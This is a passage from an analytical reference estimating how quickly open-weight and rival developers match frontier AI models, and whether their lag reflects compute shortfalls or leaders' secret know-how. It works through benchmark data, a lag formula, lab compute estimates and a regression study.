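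Their figures on release dates suggest another explanation. Leading closed developers released a new model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Dividing the closing times by these figures puts open models about 2.4 releases behind in the first era, 2.2 in the second, and 2.9 or 3.7 in the third. Measured in releases, open developers did not get any faster. (Recent releases may be smaller steps, in which case this comparison is too harsh on them.)

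SemiAnalysis sells its research to subscribers, and a simple rule with obvious consequences for AI companies' profits is easy to sell, so the rule needs checking. That isn't a reason to reject the data, most of which the firm produced by running the benchmarks itself. The fall in catch-up time from well over a year to around half a year looks real, but there is too little evidence for the halving rule to use it in a forecast. The rule would put the next catch-up time at about 2.4 months, less than the roughly three months a new training run takes.

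Other estimates differ on whether the gap has narrowed or grown since early 2025. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb finds that it peaked at almost 10 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to 2 to 3.5 months. The gap also narrowed on AISI's cyber tests, where it was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. The WeirdML team, however, finds that the gap has grown since R1.

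### Published averages and why they disagree

Epoch AI's estimates have changed a good deal. Its November 2024 report put the lag of open models at 5 to 22 months depending on the benchmark, which Ben Cottier, again the lead researcher, summarized to TIME as about one year. In October 2025 Epoch AI gave an average of three months (more exactly 3.5, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3). By May 2026 the average was four months, and in October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months.

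The October 2025 average differs from the 2024 report mainly because Epoch AI had moved from separate benchmarks to the ECI and counted statistical ties as matches. The average covers everything since January 2023, including most of the period behind the 2024 report, so the figures don't show a collapse in 2025 followed by a partial recovery.

The rise from three months to four is also hard to interpret because the two averages are weighted differently. The October 2025 figure is the average time taken to match a score, with every point on the ECI scale weighted equally. The May 2026 figure averages how far behind the best open model was on each day, so every day counts equally. Suppose an open model is three months behind on its release and no better one appears for four months. Its lag is three months when counted by score but averages five months when counted by day, because the daily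 lag grows from three months to seven.

Raschka and Epoch AI also count from different dates. Suppose closed models reach level A in January and level B in April, and an open model reaches A in June. Raschka would count from January, when a closed model first reached A, and get five months. Epoch AI's daily method counts from April, when the frontier moved beyond A, and gets two months. Raschka's figure is the catch-up time that matters for novelty, whereas Epoch AI's is the age of the oldest advance that open models have not yet matched.

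Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months between 2023 and late 2025, with a mean of seven. This is twice its average gap for open models over nearly the same period, although almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the reason is that Llama 3.1 405B, an American model, narrowed the open-weight gap but not the Chinese one. The Chinese estimate also counts a match only when scores are within one point, which is stricter than a statistical tie. Its mean is weighted by day, so the 14 months in which no Chinese model matched GPT-4 count heavily toward it.

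The choice of test can matter even more. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, by yaroslavvb's count, but about eight months behind in CAISI's evaluation, which rated it similar to GPT-5. CAISI estimated the capability of 35 models from 16 benchmarks, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, released the same month as V4 Pro, scored 460 points higher, which corresponds to about 12 times the odds.

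CAISI's catch-up estimate of eight months is compatible with Epoch AI's average of four. On Epoch AI's scores, Kimi K2.6 was the first open model to pass GPT-5, after 8.4 months. Epoch AI's average is lower mostly because it counts a tie as catching up and measures from the later date.

CAISI's next estimate was shorter. In an assessment completed in July 2026, it judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older (CAISI, 2026). Two models from two companies are not enough to show that the Chinese lag was shrinking.

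Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has an even wider spread of estimates. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was good at both. The ECI includes FrontierMath, where Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its cyber skills were significantly below those of the newest frontier models.

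Kimi K3 is not unusual. SPAR (2026), a dashboard that tracks American and Chinese models, finds that the measured gap between them varies nearly fivefold depending on the metric. It also finds that developers' own scores average five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries. Self-reporting should therefore distort a lag less when both developers report their own scores than when only the rival does.

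Finally, the same test can give several lags for one model. Besides the 64 days to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and the 93 days by 3 December 2026, Raschka's data allow a third figure of 52 days, from when Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level to when Moonshot announced its model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) dates that announcement to 23 October. The 52-day figure is the better measure of how quickly Moonshot caught up, while the 64-day figure shows when the capability became downloadable.

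### How fast other closed developers catch up

Researchers have published much less on closed rivals, although these are the more informative comparison for judging novelty. The Decoder reports that the leading model on the ECI changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for just over three months. These figures are for individual models, so a model's lead can end when its own developer replaces it, even if no rival has caught up.

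Epoch AI's table of scores from May 2026 makes it possible to count only matches by a different company:

| Leading model | First higher score from another company | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 56 days |
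| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | 14 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 14 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | None by 28 May 2026 | More than 84 days |

The median catch-up interval is about 40 days. The last interval is probably too long, because Epoch AI had no score for Claude Mythos Preview. scaling01 estimates that the model would have scored about 161, above GPT-5.4 Pro's 157.7. That score would have ended the interval after 33 days.

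A rival that passes the leader after 14 days must already have been training its model, so the interval reflects the two companies' release schedules, not how hard the work was to reproduce. Many of these leads are also tiny. GPT-5.2 passed Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, although the uncertainty range on each score is about ten points wide.

Leads based on a new method have lasted longer. On Epoch AI's October 2025 ECI scores, Anthropic took 5.4 months to pass o1-preview, which it did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Gopher followed GPT-3 by seven months, and Claude 3 Opus followed GPT-4 by almost a year. The 32-step cyber attack is a counterexample, since GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview's first result within weeks.

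### Choosing a base rate

Six months is a reasonable starting point for open-weight rivals, and anything from three to nine months is ordinary. The six open-weight intervals in the first table that begin with o1-preview or a later model have a median of roughly five and a half to six months, depending on which version of R1 counts as the match. Outside estimates are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months from external data, and *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

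The starting estimate should therefore depend on the type of test. Four months is more suitable for a score on a public index, eight for private questions, and six or seven for cyber skills. The GPT-3 and GPT-4 intervals should get little weight because far fewer companies could train such models at the time. The estimate should also depend on which open-weight developer is the rival, since Amazon's Ergo was almost three times as far behind at its release as Kimi K3.1 Pro was.

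Closed developers need a separate base rate because many open-weight developers are what Epoch AI calls "compute-poor". Among closed developers, a small lead on a general index normally lasts one to two months, so such a lead is hardly evidence of a secret. For a capability that looks like a real jump, the better comparisons are GPT-3, GPT-4, o1-preview and the 32-step attack, where the lags ran from a few weeks to almost a year. These four cases are too few and too varied to average. They suggest only that an analyst should start looking for a special explanation when a well-funded closed rival has not matched a jump after about six months.

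## Calculating the lag that a compute shortage alone would cause

Open-weight rivals typically take about six months to match a closed model. To judge whether that lag is evidence that the leader knows something its rivals don't, an analyst needs to know how long a rival with the same knowledge but less compute would take.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes how better methods gradually bring a capability within reach of a developer with a moderate budget. By then, the largest investor has used the same methods to reach more advanced capabilities.

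### The formula

A short formula can turn this process into a number of months. It is this reference's own simplified model, not a published result. It uses four symbols:

- R is the leader's compute divided by the rival's on the day the leader reaches the capability.
- k is the factor by which the rival's compute grows each year.
- a is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year through methods that everybody knows.
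- L is the lag in years.

On the day the leader gets there, the rival has 1/R of the effective compute it needs. A year later it has k times as much compute and gets a times as much out of each operation, so its effective compute has grown by a factor of ka. After L years it has grown by (ka)^L. The rival catches up when this growth equals the original gap:

(ka)^L = R

Taking logarithms gives

L = ln R / (ln k + ln a)

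Suppose the leader has ten times the rival's compute, and each year the rival's compute quadruples and efficiency improves sixfold. The lag is then 2.30 / (1.39 + 1.79) = 0.72 years, or about 8.7 months. If the rival's compute only doubles and efficiency triples each year, the lag is about 15.4 months.

The lag depends on the logarithm of the gap, so doubling the gap adds only 2.6 months at the faster growth rates. The leader's growth does not affect this lag, since the rival only has to reach a fixed level. But if the leader's compute grows faster than the rival's, R will be larger for the next capability, and so will the lag.

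### Adding secrets and copying

Now suppose the leader's secrets make its compute S times as effective as common methods would. Suppose also that the rival gets a D-fold gain from copying the leader, whether by distillation or by picking up its ideas. The leader's secrets lengthen the lag and the rival's copying shortens it:

L = (ln R + ln S − ln D) / (ln k + ln a)

An analyst who has observed the lag can rearrange this to find

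S/D = (ka)^L / R

With the faster growth rates and a tenfold compute gap, a lag of 4 months gives S/D = 0.29, which means the rival has gained about 3.5 times as much from copying as the leader has from secrets. A lag of 14 months gives S/D = 4.1, so the leader has a net advantage of about 4x.

An analyst can calculate only this ratio from the lag, not S itself. The lag would be four months if the leader had no secrets and the rival gained 3.5x by copying, but also if the leader had a tenfold secret and the rival gained 35x. So a short lag can't show that a capability involved no secret, unless the analyst has a separate reason to think D was small.

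Rivals may also need time to notice the new capability and train a model. If that takes a fixed three months, the analyst should subtract three months from the observed lag before using the formula. The table shows the results of this adjustment for lags of 4, 7 and 14 months, which are Epoch AI's shortest, average and longest gaps between Chinese and American models. R is 10 in every case.

| Observed lag | k = 4, a = 6, no delay | k = 4, a = 6, three-month delay | k = 2, a = 3, no delay | k = 2, a = 3, three-month delay |
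|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Rival 3.5x | Rival 7.7x | Rival 5.5x | Rival 8.6x |
| 7 months | Rival 1.6x | Rival 3.5x | Rival 3.5x | Rival 5.5x |
| 14 months | Leader 4.1x | Leader 1.8x | Rival 1.2x | Rival 1.9x |

At the faster growth rates, the delay changes every answer by a factor of 2.2. The choice of growth rates matters even more for the longest lag, because it determines which side had the net advantage.

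Whether to subtract the delay depends on what the rival was doing when the leader made its announcement. A rival that has to start from nothing needs the full three months or more. If both companies were already training models, and the lag is measured from one release to the other, their training times roughly cancel out. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, and estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile.

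### How large the compute gap is

The gap in computing power among the big American developers is small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. OpenAI had about 1.74 million (with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million), Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million.

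OpenAI thus had about 1.5x as much compute as Anthropic, which at the faster growth rates would put Anthropic 1.4 months behind. It had 2.8x as much as SpaceXAI, which would put SpaceXAI 3.9 months behind. Closed developers normally lead one another by one to two months on a general index, so ordinary differences in compute could explain leads of that size without any secrets.

Claude Mythos Preview is different because Anthropic probably had less total compute than OpenAI. R would be about 0.7, and the formula would give OpenAI a negative lag. A general shortage of chips therefore can't explain even a few weeks of OpenAI's lag. However, total compute includes the chips that serve customers, and Anthropic may have put more of its compute into one model.

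The gap with Chinese developers is much larger, but its size depends on which compute an analyst counts. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Zakaria adds up legal purchases, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and rented access abroad. The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is more than OpenAI has, but dozens of companies share it and use much of it to run products.

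Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates from the demand side that China's dedicated training chips amount to only about 128,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training in 2025, and that share may have been almost seven times China's whole training pool. Corvino's figure is very rough, because it starts from the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for one model, adds 50% for suspected under-reporting, and scales up to the rest of the industry.

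A national shortage doesn't necessarily mean smaller training runs either. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put American compute at roughly ten times China's, but noted that a country with fewer chips can still concentrate them on a few important models. It loses the ability to run many such projects at once.

Company accounts offer a more direct comparison. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Using stock market filings, they estimate that MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million over slightly later 12-month periods. OpenAI therefore spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai, well above the tenfold gap that Epoch AI uses as a rule of thumb for compute-poor developers.

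Final training runs were 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Comparing only those runs lowers the ratios to about 15 for MiniMax and 18 for Z.ai. With the faster growth rates, ratios from 15 to 35 would give lags of about 10 to 13 months. A ratio of 10 is therefore reasonable for a fairly strong follower such as DeepSeek, but too low to apply to all Chinese companies.

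### How fast the gap closes

For k, the analyst needs the growth rate of the rival's compute, which is harder to find than the leader's. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. But that rate is for the largest training runs, most of which belong to leaders.

Epoch AI found that, in data up to January 2025, training compute for leading Chinese models grew 2.9x a year, compared with 4.8x elsewhere. A different statistical fit put Chinese growth at 3.5x. At 2.9x a year, Chinese developers would have needed about two years to reach the compute that others were already using, which implies a gap of about 8x. If efficiency also improved sixfold a year, the formula gives a lag of about nine months instead.

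DeepSeek's recent models suggest even slower growth. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with 49 billion parameters active for each one. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, that took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 had used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP 15 months earlier. That is a doubling each year, so 2 looks like a better value of k for DeepSeek than 4.

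The value of a is even less certain. Epoch AI's sixfold estimate falls between two others. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds about 3x a year from the falling price of using open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's best guess is 10x, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. With R = 10 and k = 4, the lag is 13.3 months at 2x and 5.2 months at 50x.

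MIRI's figures of 16x to 60x would give lags of 5 to 6.6 months, surprisingly close to the lags of open-weight developers. But the later models that MIRI measured may have benefited from distillation and from knowing that the capability level was possible. If so, using these figures as the value of a already includes part of D, and adding all of D would count that part twice. The estimates for individual capability levels also varied widely, from about 2x to 30,000x a year, and a critic replied that later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks.

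The most defensible values for a rival like DeepSeek are probably R = 10, k = 2 and a = 6, which give a lag of 11.1 months. The usual lag of six months is much shorter and implies a net gain for the rival of about 2.9x. So open-weight developers seem to catch up faster than a compute shortage alone would allow. The leaders may still have valuable secrets, but copying or the followers' own good ideas have more than offset them.

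### Checking against pairs of models

Estimates of the compute behind individual models offer a check that does not depend on k. By the time a rival matches a capability, its compute has already grown, so the ratio between the two models includes that growth. Call this ratio M. The rival's net gain is then

D/S = M / a^L

Using M in place of R in the earlier formula would count the growth twice. For o1 and DeepSeek-R1, the rival's net gain would come out as 3.2x instead of 5.3x.

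The table applies the new formula to five pairs. All the compute estimates except V4 Pro's come from Epoch AI, and the one for o1 is from its *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

| Leader and training compute (FLOP) | Rival and training compute (FLOP) | Lag | M | Rival's net gain if a = 6 | Rival's net gain if a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, 4 × 10²⁵ | DeepSeek-R1, 4 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 months, from o1-preview | 10 | 5.3x | 6.8x |
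| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.3 × 10²⁵ | R1-0528, 4 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 months | 8 | 5.2x | 6.2x |
| GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Kimi K2.5, 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 months | 11 | 4.9x | 6.8x |
| GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 9.7 × 10²⁴ | About 8 months, in CAISI's tests | 7 | 2.1x | 3.3x |
| Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | Kimi K2.5, 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 months | 86 | 32x | 47x |

The first three pairs agree on a net gain of about 5x if efficiency grows sixfold a year. This fits Epoch AI's guess that distillation narrows the compute gap several times over. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Epoch AI labels its figures for o1 and GPT-5 as speculative. The one for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and spent relatively little on post-training. If OpenAI used half as much compute as Epoch AI thinks, the rival's gain also halves, and Anthropic's disclosure showed that such outside estimates can be too high.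 (Kimi K2.5 also scored 1.8 points below GPT-5 on the ECI, so it is a match only if one allows for the margin of error.)

In the two GPT-5 rows, the rival's gain falls from about 5x to 2x under CAISI's stricter evaluation. Some of the apparent success at copying in the first three rows may therefore come from public benchmarks that overstate a rival's capabilities.

xAI's Grok 4 is a reason not to assume that leaders are efficient. Epoch AI thinks it was probably inefficient for its size, and OpenAI's o3 scored almost the same. xAI seems to have made up for weaker methods with more chips. In the formula, S would be below 1, so most of the 32x difference probably comes from xAI's inefficiency rather than Moonshot's copying.

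### Where the model breaks

The formula works best when more compute and better methods can substitute for each other. A new kind of training, such as reasoning training, breaks this assumption. After o1-preview appeared, the top ECI score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A rival that did not know how to train a reasoning model could not have matched those results by waiting for a few more chips. Its lag would have been mostly the time it took to learn the method, whatever the value of R.

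The order in which rivals caught up with o1-preview also suggests this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic's 2024 cloud computing bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's. At the faster growth rates, a gap of that size would put Anthropic about 3.5 months behind OpenAI, well ahead of any developer with a tenth of OpenAI's compute. Yet DeepSeek matched o1-preview on several benchmarks after 4.3 months, while Anthropic took 5.4 months to pass it on the ECI. The tests differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but compute did not determine the order.

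Efficiency may also grow at different rates for leaders and followers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer methods at different amounts of compute. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but the gain could be only 20-fold for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. Most of the gain came from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which improves efficiency more as training runs get bigger. A follower with smaller runs would therefore have a lower value of *a* than the leader.

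*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that only about 2.6x of the gain between 2012 and 2023 was independent of scale, or roughly 9% a year. If a follower gained only that 9% a year, it would take 18.7 months to close a tenfold gap, even if its compute quadrupled every year. This is an extreme case, because a follower with growing compute also gets some of the scale-dependent gains.

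Experiments also complicate the calculation, because R can describe either the final training run or all research compute. Compute for the final run determines whether a rival can build the model once it knows how, and total research compute also affects how soon it learns how. Denain and Wu suggest that followers should be able to skip many of the leader's experiments and so use a larger share of their compute on final runs, but they find that this fits MiniMax and not Z.ai. Even MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, so there's little evidence so far that followers save much compute this way.

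D is unlikely to stay constant either. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that relies on its own research and diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion is strongest when the gap is wide and fades as the gap narrows. The follower then has to close the rest of the gap through its own research, which a lack of compute slows down. A copying gain estimated from a distant follower would therefore be too high for one that has nearly caught up.

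If the estimate of R is twice its true value, S/D comes out at half its true value, however long the lag. An error in a has less effect when the lag is short, because the formula raises a to the power of L. Tripling a changes the result by a factor of 1.4 for a lag of 4 months, but by a factor of 3.6 for a lag of 14 months.

If a rival has one-tenth of the leader's compute, that shortage alone would cause a lag of between 7.5 months (assuming growth rates of k = 4 and a = 10) and 15.4 months (assuming k = 2 and a = 3). A three-month delay raises the upper figure to 18.4 months. A lag of less than seven months is therefore no evidence that the leader's secrets slowed the rival more than copying helped it, while a lag of more than 18 months would be fairly strong evidence that they did. For lags in between, the conclusion depends on growth rates that nobody knows well.

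## Checking the result against direct estimates of scale and know-how

Open-weight developers usually catch up in about six months, sooner than their shortage of compute would suggest, so they seem to gain more from copying than the leaders gain from secrets. But that inference attributes everything compute can't explain to know-how, including any error in the compute figures. Comparing the scores and training compute of many models is a more direct check. The largest study of this kind credits compute with nearly all progress at the frontier, whereas Anthropic, which knows its own figures, credits better methods.

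### What explains the scores of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. They fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ c + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, and c is its training compute. The term δ depends only on which of three periods the model came out in, so it captures progress that all developers share. The term ν depends only on the developer, and is what the title calls "secret sauce". The term ε is the remainder, the efficiency of the individual model.

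The estimated value of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other term by β converts it into an equivalent number of tenfold increases in compute. For the last period, δ is 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, so a developer in late 2024 needed about 7.5 times less compute than one in early 2023 to get the same score.

They use a Shapley decomposition to divide the differences between models among the factors, which accounts for overlap between them. Suppose compute alone would explain 40% of the variation in scores, the developer's identity alone 30%, and both together 50%. Compute adds 40 percentage points if it enters the calculation first, but only 20 if it enters second. The Shapley method averages over the possible orders, so compute gets 30 points and the developer 20.

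Compute explains 32% of the variation across all 809 models, and 45% among the 122 models from major developers. Depending on the sample, the developer's identity explains 14% to 34% and shared progress 3% to 10%. Another 32% to 47% is specific to individual models.

The main finding, that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a separate calculation on just two models. Mertens and colleagues took the best model in their data from the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and calculated how much of each model's score came from each term in the equation. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5.

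By their figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2. That alone would have raised the left side of the equation by 2.9, more than the actual rise of 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3. The model terms subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 did by Meta's.

### What these numbers imply for a lag

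If compute decides who leads, a rival with as much compute as the leader should match a new model about as soon as it can train one. A rival with a tenth as much should lag by the time the formula gives when it assumes no secrets and no copying. The shared gain of 7.5x is about 3.5x a year, since the midpoints of the two periods are some 19 months apart. At that rate, if the rival's compute doubles each year, its lag would be about 14 months. The yearly rate is uncertain, though, because in the regression the whole gain falls between the first and second periods and none between the second and third.

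The developer terms are the study's closest equivalent to S, the leader's advantage from secrets. The table converts six of them into compute, relative to small developers. The ranges are rough 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors, treating β as exact.

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60.5x | 37x to 99x |
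| xAI | 13x | 0.2x to 950x |
| OpenAI | 10x | 0.2x to 550x |
| Anthropic | 9x | 0.2x to 380x |
| Google | 6x | 2x to 19x |
| DeepSeek | 2.3x | 0.6x to 8x |

The study's ranges for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too wide to show whether these companies have any efficiency advantage. Its estimate for OpenAI is that the company gets 4.6 times as much out of its compute as DeepSeek does. If that estimate is right, it would add about seven months to DeepSeek's lag, assuming DeepSeek's compute doubles and its efficiency grows sixfold each year.

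Microsoft's 60x figure is much firmer but a poor guide to secrets at the frontier. Microsoft is known for small models, and it trained its Phi series partly on text written by larger models. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and "teacher models" as secret sauce, so some of the 60x may come from a larger model's help rather than a method nobody else knew.

The study also finds large differences between models from the same developer. A model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th, which at the same growth rates is equivalent to about 18 months of lag. Some of the spread must come from errors in the compute figures and from tuning models for particular subjects (the spread was 186x on a set of hard mathematics problems). Even so, a lag based on one release may reflect that release more than the rival, so it's better to average over several.

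The regression also keeps each developer's term fixed for the whole two and a half years. If OpenAI had discovered something in early 2024 and rivals had worked it out by the autumn, the regression would have attributed the benefit partly to the model terms and later to shared progress. Catch-up time is meant to detect this kind of temporary advantage, so a small developer share doesn't rule out valuable secrets that lasted a few months.

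For levels that some model has already reached, the same study gives know-how much more credit. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to the 50-fold drop. (A score of 15% is low, and the 50-fold figure flatters the last model, Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made it by trimming a larger model, whose training cost the figure leaves out.)

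### The compute figures are the weak point

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the study uses a guess from the website LifeArchitect.ai that comes to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model that xAI pretrained on more data than anyone had used before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The study's starting point, Llama 2 70B, is also questionable. It was the best model of its period only in this dataset, since OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 four months earlier.

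Together these choices produce the 5,000-fold growth in compute. Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year would give about 13-fold growth over the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. If we replace 5,000 with 13 and keep the other estimates unchanged, compute contributes 0.9 instead of 2.9, slightly more than the 0.7 from shared progress.

Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the guesses are uncertain and repeat the analysis without them. DeepSeek V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, and compute still contributes more than shared progress, 1.5 against 0.7. But the compute figure for V3 also looks wrong. At 10^25.8 FLOP, it is about 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. The study apparently multiplies the number of training tokens by all 671 billion of V3's parameters, although only 37 billion are active for each token. Using only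 the active parameters lowers compute's contribution to about 0.5, below that of shared progress. The same mistake would make DeepSeek look less efficient than it was. These corrections are rough because refitting the regression would change the other terms too.

The choice of test seems to matter less, since compute's share at the frontier was still 73–75% on the mathematics problems. A more serious problem is that the study excludes ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because it has no data on the compute they use while answering. Adding them back makes frontier progress less dependent on scale, though compute remains the largest factor.

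The study's data also end too early to be of much use for the current period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the faster rise in the top ECI score to April 2024, so the study covers only the first year of that rise and excludes the reasoning models that probably caused it.

### Anthropic's account of its own models

Kaplan has the figures that outsiders have to guess. In a December 2026 statement, he disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and said that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. According to 机器之心, he also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any training run, though he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

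*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that the limit covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The limit is also consistent with an earlier correction from Anthropic, which told a writer in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). If Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is right, a 2026 model below the limit used at most about three times as much compute.

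However, "most" leaves room for exceptions. In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the Mythos and Fable models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 too. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 series and has now cut that severalfold. Kaplan's general statement may therefore not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which makes the jump with that model harder to explain.

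The best evidence for Kaplan's view comes from OpenAI's models. The table shows the pretraining losses that 机器之心 gives for four models, alongside their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
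| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The 88% share attributed to compute is based on GPT-4.5. But o1 scored higher than GPT-4.5, even though it predicted text no better than GPT-4o had. Outside estimates suggest that o1 used about a hundredth of GPT-4.5's compute. Even if the estimate for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, o1 would still have used only about a tenth as much. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, but scale alone can't explain o1's higher score.

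Anthropic has an interest in how people read these figures. Kaplan was replying to an OpenAI proposal to limit pretraining loss, and Anthropic wants regulators to rely less on the 10²⁶ threshold. Evidence that compute is a poor measure of capability helps its case, and crediting its success to ingenuity flatters the company. But its co-founder Sam McCandlish says that disclosure has a competitive downside. IT之家 reports that he also says the lower threshold Anthropic supports could affect it more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. Anthropic can't see its peers' figures, so its belief is weak evidence about them.

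The claim about 10²⁶ FLOP is specific enough for an auditor to contradict, which makes it more credible than the looser claim that algorithms "dominated". The looser claim does have some outside support. AP (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who wrote that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

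### How fast methods improve and where the gains come from

Anson Ho and four co-authors produced Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. They combined the ECI trend with estimates of frontier models' training compute, worked out how much of the rise in capability the extra compute could explain, and attributed the rest to better software. An earlier study found a rate of about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, but MIRI notes that this study focused on pretraining.

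Errors in the compute figures also make this method less accurate. Suppose the estimates are accurate at the start of a three-year period but three times too high at the end. Compute then grew more slowly than estimated, so efficiency must have grown faster to produce the same models, by nearly 9x a year instead of 6x.

Sixfold growth in efficiency and fivefold growth in compute multiply to 30-fold growth in effective compute a year. Efficiency accounts for 53% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency really grew nearly ninefold and compute correspondingly less, efficiency's share rises to 63%. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% to 80% for this share. Once adjusted for Anthropic's disclosure, the Epoch AI estimate is therefore fairly close to Kaplan's position.

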